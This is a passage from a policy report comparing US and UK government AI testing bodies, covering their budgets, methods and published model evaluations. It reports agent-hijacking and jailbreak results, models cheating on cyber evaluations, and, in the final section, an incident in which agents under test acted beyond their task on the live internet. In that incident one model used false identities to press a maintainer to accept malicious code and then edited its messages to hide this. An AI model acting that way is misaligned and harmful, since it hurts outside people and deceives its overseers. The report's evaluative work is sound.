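NIST can also have a single company build a test. In February 2025, Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to companies and governments, agreed to work with the US centre under a two-party CRADA, separate from the consortium's. Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had the expertise and capacity to build good evaluations, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

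According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the test's 600 questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them before Scale included them. Experts from the centre and elsewhere in government advised on the scope and the categories of question. The questions cover how to design, synthesise and purify molecules, and how to check the result. They sound like those of a working chemist, whereas many safety tests use openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse.

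When Scale ran the test, the average model got about half of the questions right. Scale also gave dual-use chemistry tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one. Sehwag had told FedScoop that Scale wanted to know how much a novice would gain from a model, but people with chemistry degrees already have training, so the result is better evidence about junior chemists than about amateurs. An amateur might gain more, because they have more to learn, or less, because they may not know enough to use a correct answer.

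The results on judgement are more worrying. Scale asked the models to rate how serious the potential misuse was, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'. Sehwag had expected models to refuse most often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she found no such pattern. A company that reports only how often its model refuses openly harmful requests would miss this problem. DualChem therefore shows that a partner can produce useful findings and that a government can get it to study the right problems.

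The centre's ability to test models independently depends partly on who holds the questions. Fenkell said that Scale had kept them out of circulation so that they would be new to any model. Scale did not say in its announcement whether the centre has a copy. A copy would let the centre test new models as soon as they arrived and check Scale's results itself, instead of going back to Scale each time.

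It also matters who owns the partner. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after Scale's agreement with the centre. The purchase isn't evidence that anyone skewed the test, but a contractor can't get rid of an owner as easily as Hogarth could sell his Anthropic shares after he joined the British taskforce.

The first test took about 20 months from agreement to publication. Some of that time may have gone on planning and administration, so the next test could be quicker. Fenkell said that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about, and he called the partnership a possible "blueprint". He has a commercial reason to say so, but the idea is still attractive because one small government team could commission tests in chemistry, biology and hacking at the same time. In Fenkell's version, the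 government would still analyse the results and decide policy, so it would need its own staff who could recognise a bad test.

### Testing on hidden data

In late July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform on which it runs the tests itself. NIST (2026) describes AITE as "a neutral 3rd party" for hosting tests on data that developers have not seen. AITE belongs to a different part of NIST from the US centre.

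The platform brings together data providers and model providers. A data provider, such as a laboratory, submits a dataset that no one else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it. A model provider submits an AI model. NIST runs the model on the hidden data in an isolated environment, scores it and plans to publish the result on a leaderboard that names the model and gives the uncertainty in its score. The data provider learns which models do its work well without having to organise a test, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others. Because the model provider never receives the data, it can't train its next model on it. NIST treats both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

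The method deals well with overfitting, but the subjects tested are less useful for anyone worried about dangerous models. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) called AITE a vehicle for safety analysis, but the platform's first three tests measure how well models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. One involves quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons, and another has models answer questions about events in videos. High scores on all three would not rule out a model helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

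AITE is also new, and it started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but it has set no dates for its four phases of growth, which depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST's *FAQs* for the platform warn against assuming that a model will do as well on new data as it did on these few tests. Entry is also voluntary, so a developer that expects to come last can stay away.

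### Companies that help to write the methods

A sceptic would point out that the consortium's members include the companies whose models most need testing, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If these companies help decide how to measure AI, they may favour measures on which their own models do well, or wording vague enough for anyone to satisfy. This could happen without any conspiracy, because engineers tend to recommend what they already do.

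Laurie Locascio, then the director of NIST, said at the consortium's first full meeting that it was rare to see so many organisations "selflessly working with one another" and with government (from NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*). Her description was generous, and Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, was more candid about his company's motives. In NIST's collection of statements, he presented membership as a way to help inform international standards in the interest of Amazon's customers and the communities where it works.

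Any organisation with something technical to offer can join NIST's consortium, so a developer has to make its case in front of universities, civil society groups and specialist evaluators who may disagree. NIST's staff write the final guidance, and people outside the consortium can comment on drafts. This arrangement is a reasonable defence against one company capturing a document, but a weaker one against the large companies as a group. Members pay their own way, and large companies can afford to send more people to more meetings than a charity can. Establishing whether developers have in fact weakened any of NIST's guidance would take a line-by-line comparison of drafts, comments and final texts.

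### What the consortium has produced

Another complaint is that guidance doesn't measure what AI models can do. A company could carry out every action in the Generative AI Profile and the government would still not know whether the company's latest model can hack into a bank.

The consortium's record bears this out. At the December 2024 meeting, by which time it had more than 290 members, they presented three main pieces of work:

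- findings on the template for voluntary risk reporting
- ideas for improving evaluations of chemical and biological misuse, covering what a model can do, how an attacker might use it and how to design the test
- an assessment of how to protect models from misuse when companies offer them as an online service, with the next steps for research

None of these is an evaluation of a named frontier model, and the 2026 task groups are not due to produce one either. DualChem produced results for frontier models, but it came from Scale's separate agreement with the centre.

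In 2023 NIST promised to use the consortium to assess "test systems and prototypes" to inform later measurement. It never said that the consortium would evaluate frontier models, and MeriTalk describes the US centre as the federal body responsible for that. This division of labour makes sense, since the people who write a test method don't have to run every test. But however good the consortium's methods are, the government will learn about a new model from them only if the centre has enough people to use them.

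## The case that money explains the gap: NIST's own small testing team

Araujo and colleagues reported that the US centre had around a dozen staff in October 2024. Some of them were as well qualified to test frontier models as anyone at the UK institute. Paul Christiano, whom the Commerce Department named head of AI safety that April, was responsible for designing and running the tests. He had led research at OpenAI on getting language models to do what people intend, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began. The chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST, where she had led work on the AI Risk Management Framework.

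People who think money explains the difference between the two countries argue that NIST's testing team was a laboratory too, but had to run on about a ninth of the British one's money. They say it is therefore misleading to contrast a British laboratory with an American convenor.

The centre also had some of the advantages that the UK institute gets from being inside government. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired, to pool agencies' knowledge of nuclear, biological and cyber threats and test AI models together. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included the National Security Agency and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The centre's dozen staff could not include an expert on every weapon, but they could ask the laboratories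 that employ such experts. The taskforce also makes the centre's spending harder to interpret, because if a nuclear physicist from another agency spends a month on a test, that agency pays for the work.

The centre now has offices in Washington and San Francisco. Its careers page lists software engineers, research scientists, cyber and biological security specialists, and experienced measurement scientists. NIST describes the centre's teams as small. One works on the security of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Another, Applied Systems, advertised for a scientist with expertise in evaluation methods to join what NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* called a "small, high-powered group".

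The centre's staff also have a lot of work besides testing. In March 2026 NIST listed five focus areas for the centre, including spreading the use of AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre also represents the United States abroad in opposing foreign rules the administration considers burdensome. The UK institute has policy staff too, but testing and research make up much more of its remit.

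The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the centre lacks the resources for its assigned work. Policymakers get few briefings on AI because the government has too few experts to give them, and the briefings they do get are "high-level and sanitized". IFP says nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Officials cannot get the answer from NIST's consortium because most of its members have no access to those networks.

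### Nine to one, or eight

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. The US centre's allocation is $10 million a year, so the UK institute has nearly nine times as much.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The reporter may have used a different British figure. In June 2025 the UK government set aside £240 million for the institute as part of a £2 billion plan for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That plan runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million, eight times the American budget.

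Headcounts allow a rough comparison of spending per person, although the dates and the types of staff do not match.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66m (about $88m) | $10m |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Around a dozen in all (October 2024) |
| Funding per person counted | At most about $880,000 | About $830,000 |

On these numbers, the two bodies had almost the same funding per tester, but the American one had far fewer testers. Besides salaries, the money has to cover things such as computing, offices and, in the British case, probably grants to outside researchers. The British figure would be lower if it included policy and operations staff. The American figure would be lower if the centre has grown since 2024. With 24 people and the same allocation, it would be about $420,000.

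The gap in staff was smaller when the two bodies were new. The UK institute had perhaps twice as many researchers in early 2024 as the American centre had staff that autumn, and the UK institute's technical staff has more than quadrupled since. The American centre had $10 million for 2024/2025, and Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. This is good evidence that money matters, since the American centre's budget did not grow while the UK institute was expanding.

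The gap is about to widen. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in his Budget four days later. Neither the Treasury's list of measures nor Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) specifies how many years the money has to last. If the institute received it all in a single year, on top of £66 million, it would have about 25 times the American centre's allocation. Spread over four years, the extra money would raise the ratio to about 13 times.

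The Treasury wants the institute to develop technical standards as well as test new systems, so some of the £120 million will pay for the kind of work that NIST does. The same Budget included £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The unit's funding is more than five times the American centre's yearly allocation.

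### How a cheap test can give the wrong answer

A small budget means fewer tests. It can also make each test less accurate, as the UK institute's researchers found when they gave the same models more computing time.

Testers measure a model's use of computing in tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. A model trying to break into a computer uses tokens to plan, run commands, read the output and try again. Testers usually set a token limit and record a failure if the model reaches it before finishing. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when researchers raised that limit in stages instead of testing each model once.

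On the institute's set of short hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the token limit. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The researchers also estimated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours, or nearly two working days, with 50 million. A minister who saw only the first estimate would underestimate what the models could do.

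The error affects long tasks most, because they need more tokens and hit the limit first. These are also the tasks that ought to worry a government most. The institute's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier experiment, described in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute ran seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

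Cheap tests also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher token limit. A government that kept its testing budget fixed would underestimate each new model by more than the last.

Extra tokens do not help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program it has written. AISI had also pointed out in March 2026 that setting the limit too high wastes money on tokens that achieve nothing. Still, hacking is a priority for both countries' testers, and it is where a low limit does the most harm. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute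 warns* (2026), published on 3 July, quoted the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

The cost of testing depends on the price of tokens, which varies a great deal between models. Suppose a tester pays $5 per million tokens and runs 78 hacking tasks ten times each. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, testing one model costs at most about $10,000. With a limit of 50 million, it costs at most $195,000, or 2% of the US centre's yearly allocation. At the higher limit, testing 16 models, the number the UK institute tested in its first year, would cost up to $3.1 million. That is nearly a third of the US centre's allocation, and it excludes tests for chemical or biological risks. The same bill would be less than 4% of the UK institute's budget.

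These are upper limits, because a model that succeeds early stops using tokens, and a developer might let a government test for free. At these costs, a body with $10 million could probably afford to test a few models properly, but would have to choose which ones. Staff are probably the larger cost, because somebody has to build the 78 tasks, check that they work, and replace them when models begin to solve them all.

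### Japan, Singapore and Canada

If money were the main explanation, institutes in other countries that spend more should also do more testing. Araujo and colleagues collected what was known about the institutes' funding in 2024, when several were just starting.

| Country | Known funding | Design | Testing work by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Unclear | New government institute for evaluations and standards | Published guides to evaluation and red-teaming; took part in joint tests |
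| Singapore | $37m in 2022 to set up the research centre that later became the institute | Existing research centre with a new role | Led part of a joint test of AI agents |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | New institute that works through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity | Took part in joint tests; funded outside research |

Japan's institute resembles NIST more than it does the UK institute. In September 2024 it published two guides for others to use, one on what an evaluation should cover and one on how to do red-teaming. Without a reliable budget figure, it is impossible to say whether Japan chose this work because it was cheap or because the government wanted to help companies test their own products.

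Singapore's government funded a centre to research digital trust in 2022, and gave it the extra role of safety institute in 2024. In the 2025 joint exercise, Singapore led the tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and the UK institute led the tests on cyber security. Singapore therefore had a real part in designing tests with a fraction of the UK institute's money. But the exercise tested methods, using models that were already available, to help countries agree on how to test agents.

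Canada is the most useful case for judging the argument about money. Its C$50 million over five years is about US$7 million a year, not far below the American centre's $10 million. Yet the American centre has published assessments of particular models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, while Canada's institute has mainly supported research by others. The designs of the two bodies explain this difference better than the few million dollars between their budgets.

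The European Union's AI Office, set up with €46.5 million, comes closer to the UK institute's funding. But it regulates AI across the European market as well as evaluating general-purpose models, so the money had to cover both jobs. No other government has yet put as much as the UK into a body with a similar job, so nobody can tell from these countries whether the same spending would get another government the same results.

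### The bill to put the centre into law

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the US centre in law. The centre currently depends on the support of each administration, and a statute would make it harder to close. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill would also have renamed the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the administration chose a different name three months later.

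Congress would still have to provide the authorised money through a separate spending law each year, and could choose a lower figure. Even the full $20 million a year would give the centre less than a quarter of the UK institute's present funding. Over six years it would total $120 million, less than the single increase the UK announced in October, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted to $161 million.

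Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, slightly more than the UK institute's £66 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but worried about the bill's chances. Obernolte also withdrew a second amendment that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. With that limit, the centre could receive far more money and still be unable to hire the people it wanted.

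The bill's progress may also depend on a dispute over state laws. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a wider AI law that would establish the centre and override many state AI laws. Members of Congress who want more government testing may not want to give up state laws to get it.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, the Associated Press reported. A company might want a better-funded examiner of its own products because a favourable government result would reassure customers, or because a single federal tester would be easier to deal with than fifty states. Neither motive is a reason to refuse the money, which would come from taxpayers. The UK has gone further in accepting help from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply a new government AI biosecurity laboratory, separate from the UK institute, with up to £200 million in credits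 for using their models.

More money might instead come through the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The commerce secretary had already invited the president's science adviser and the national cyber director to help manage the centre. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics worry about how the arrangement will affect the centre's independence.

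### What Congress chose to pay for

The main objection to this argument is that NIST's budget reflects what Congress wants NIST to do. Congress has paid NIST for more than a century to measure things and help industry agree on standards, and it has done the same with AI. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that NIST received $55 million for AI in the 2026 fiscal year, with $10 million going to the US centre and $45 million to other AI research. Almeida counts some red-teaming and model evaluation in the $45 million, so these figures don't cleanly separate testing from other work. But if Congress had wanted a large testing laboratory, it could have moved money within NIST's AI work to fund one.

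That year, the administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by 43%, but Congress refused and gave the agency as a whole $1.85 billion. The centre's share was about half of one per cent. Lawmakers were mostly protecting the laboratories and standards work they already knew.

The UK government designed and funded its taskforce at the same time. It announced £100 million in April 2023 and then hired staff. President Biden's executive order gave NIST new tasks but could not give it new money, so NIST had to begin with its existing staff and methods. A consortium whose members pay their own costs is an obvious choice for an agency in that position. NIST's small AI budget may therefore have encouraged it to convene others, while its reputation as a convenor gave Congress little reason to fund a laboratory. It is hard to say whether the small budget or the convening came first.

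Even all $55 million available for AI would have been less than two-thirds of what the UK institute receives, so the total did limit what NIST could build. Money explains well why the American team is small, but it is a poor explanation for some of what happened in 2026, when the centre went without a permanent leader and stopped publishing its assessments while its allocation stayed at $10 million.

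## What each side's published tests found

Between September 2025 and the start of December 2026, the UK institute published seven evaluations of named models on its own and the US centre published four, although the institute has almost nine times as much money. They published one together. The table draws on the publication lists on the AISI and NIST websites and on the evaluations themselves. It omits studies that compared many models to answer a general question. A dash means the list doesn't include that information.

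| Published | Model | Tester | Tested before general release? | Subject | Method published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Sept 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | US | No | Ability, security, censorship, cost | Yes |
| 26 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | UK | Yes, for Opus 4.5 | Misaligned behaviour | — |
| 12 Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | US | No | Ability, censorship | Yes |
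| 13 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | UK | Yes | Hacking | In outline |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US | No | Ability, cost | Yes |
| By 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | UK | — | Hacking | — |
| 13 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | UK | Yes | Hacking | — |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK | No | Hacking | In outline |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | US | No | Ability, security, safeguards | Yes |
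| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Both | No, but before the weights came out | Hacking | In outline |
| 28 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK | Yes | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations | In outline |
| 1 Dec 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | UK | — | Hacking | Yes |

NIST's list also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, so the American total may really be five.

On its own, the US centre assessed only publicly downloadable models from Chinese companies. It was following the administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to study frontier models from China and publish the results. The UK institute wrote mostly about closed American models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, and depended on those companies for access.

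The table omits whatever the testers did not disclose. In the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, Hogarth mentioned a test of a frontier model before its release but did not name the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the institute's former department, write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing, none of which appear in the table.

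The American gap is odder, because NIST's list has no evaluation devoted to Claude Mythos Preview even though its centre, CAISI, tested the model. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in April 2026 that CAISI was one of the few federal bodies with access to it. The model's scores appear in an appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), next to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises. CAISI published these original government results on the strongest American models of the time only for comparison with a Chinese model.

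### The UK institute's simulated networks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general sale because of its hacking ability. Six days later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results from two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag tasks at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

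Those tasks measure one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to complete many steps in sequence. The institute also used The Last Ones, its 20-hour attack on a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps from exploring the network to controlling all of it. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Counting steps was a good decision because a pass-or-fail test would have given Opus 4.6 zero, even though it completed half the steps on average.

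Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The institute cautioned that because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network, the failure was poor evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished it before, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out.

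In April the institute had concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given a way in. It did not claim more than that because neither test network had defenders who fought back, and the tests did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute also warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. That happened quickly, and by late July four closed models on public sale had finished The Last Ones, as had Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to let anyone download it.

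GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy, the harder network, which has stronger security controls, in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault in the institute's equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which is why the institute wrote of "every completed run". An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which makes it unlikely that the network was simply easy.

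Constantin gives a time of five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the AI Security Institute put the median cost of a run at $168. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

The institute stated several limits to the result. The safeguards were off, so both models gave more help than an ordinary customer would get. Nobody was defending the network. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than the staff had intended, and gaining that access is a large part of many real attacks. However, there was no planted route to find, so the models had to discover weaknesses that their examiners did not know about.

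Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with any true success rate above about 74%. That is ample evidence that the ability exists, but the test cannot show which of the two models is better, or how much better the next one is. The institute has not yet published results on Zero Energy for any other company's models, though it expects to test some.

Cheating by models makes all these scores less reliable. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer by a trick, its score overstates the skill being tested. Staff can catch some cheating by reading the record of what the model did, and AISI has released software to help them, but they couldn't detect it from the final scores alone.

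### The US centre's tests of Chinese models

The US centre's first large report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The centre used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. On software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also did similar work at a 35% lower cost on average.

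The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The centre tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using American frontier models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

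NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also carries a statement from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The statement is awkward at the top of a measurement agency's results, and it gives readers some reason to ask whether the centre would have published a comparison that came out the other way. The numbers could still be right, and the centre published its method so that others could check them.

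In December 2025 NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model did worse than GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering, but better than both on one of the two mathematics tests. It repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. In 2026 the centre reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its earlier finding about cost.

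The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro best illustrates the centre's method. DeepSeek's own figures put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The centre had chosen its tests in advance, and two of them used questions that it believed no model had seen during training. One of these was PortBench, which the centre's staff wrote and keep private. A model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden checks show whether the new version works. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

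To turn many scores into one estimate, the centre uses a technique from exam marking called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre estimates abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then puts the abilities on a scale where every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

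The centre arrived at "eight months" by finding when the best American models had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall ability. The figure is useful to a minister, but it averages over very different gaps. On three mathematics tests DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to the best American model, while on hacking its estimated score was 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. The centre gave each of its five subjects equal weight; the gap would have almost disappeared if it had counted only mathematics and been much larger if it had counted only hacking.

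In the hacking test, the centre also stopped each attempt at one million tokens. The UK institute allowed 50 million for harder tasks, though the two limits are not directly comparable because the centre weights tokens differently. The centre's low limit on computing may well have made GPT-5.5's lead look smaller than it was.

In July 2026 the centre published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it judged was probably the most capable downloadable model when it was released. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but the centre found it well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test. This was the second time in three months that the centre had contradicted a developer's account of its own model on the basis of a private test.

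CAISI also found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In an automated search for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other downloadable models, but not as long as the closed American ones. In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused during ten long tasks that required it to develop a working attack. Scale AI found a similar weakness with DualChem.

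The comparison favours the American models in one respect. The centre tested their safeguards as the public receives them, with the developers' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its commercial service. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 also gets it without any such filters, so the comparison describes the risk fairly, but it is a less fair measure of how carefully each company trained its model.

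### Joint tests

The two governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. They published the results of two pre-deployment tests that year, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The American body was small and barely a year old, but it was evidently able to help test unreleased models from two leading companies.

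Their next joint assessment of a single named model came more than 18 months later. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights, the files needed to run it, available by 27 July. The two bodies ran two tests on the model and published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most serious outcome, which would let an attacker run any program, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with 21% in the US centre's report a week earlier, so a difference of a few points means little.

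In the second test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. A government reading this before 27 July would have learned that criminals were about to get a free model that could occasionally take over a poorly defended company network, and that this model was well behind the best closed ones.

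The assessment is in both bodies' names and does not state who ran which test. The Last Ones belongs to the UK institute. The US centre had already adapted ExploitBench for its report on GLM-5.2, and the charts of both the benchmark and the trend over time credit it. The Decoder also attributes the trend analysis to the centre. Most likely, the UK institute supplied The Last Ones network and the US centre did most of the rest, but staff from both bodies may have worked on each part.

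The centre's contribution also depended partly on British software. It rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, and had already used Inspect's standard agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK spending on Inspect has therefore made American testing cheaper, which a comparison of the two budgets does not show.

AISI and the US centre separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which happened to provide a check on each other's work. AISI used its own hacking tasks and simulated networks, and found that these models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier. The US centre found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was level with that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Its eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is harder to compare because it covered five subjects. The two bodies used mostly different tests but got similar results for GLM-5.2, and neither relied on Z.ai, which had published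 no hacking results of its own.

### When agents under test attacked real people

On 28 July 2026, the UK institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems during a routine test of AI models' hacking ability. Staff had run the test 122 times with seven models. When they reviewed the records, they found ten runs in which an AI agent had gone beyond its task and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

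The staff counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real harm. But the institute admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

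On these figures, about one in five of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These are not reliable estimates of the models' normal rates. The runs influenced each other, because one agent left public messages for others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. The conditions were also unusual, since the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but others misbehaved with correct instructions.

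The institute accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alarm, but the agents had started misbehaving three days earlier, on 25 July.

Some of the burden fell on people outside the AI Security Institute, including the maintainer who had to deal with its agent pretending to be several people. The institute also lost testing time while it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and several of its teams worked on security. Before resuming, it tightened limits on internet access, added monitoring during each run, and reviewed how it designs its tests. It also planned an outside review by METR.

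A body that only convened others would not have caused this incident, but it would not have discovered that a model could behave this way either. The institute wrote that it had never before seen these risks appear so clearly in the real world without prompting. That defence has some force, but the institute could have learned much the same thing more safely. Its fully simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, published in September, found similar unsanctioned attacks without putting real computers at risk. Perhaps nobody would have thought to build that test before July. Even so, the incident is a reason to require more of a government laboratory than good scientists, because its mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part.

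NIST responded to such incidents in its usual way, by publishing a document from the US centre on how organisations should prepare for and respond to incidents while training and evaluating AI.

### What developers changed

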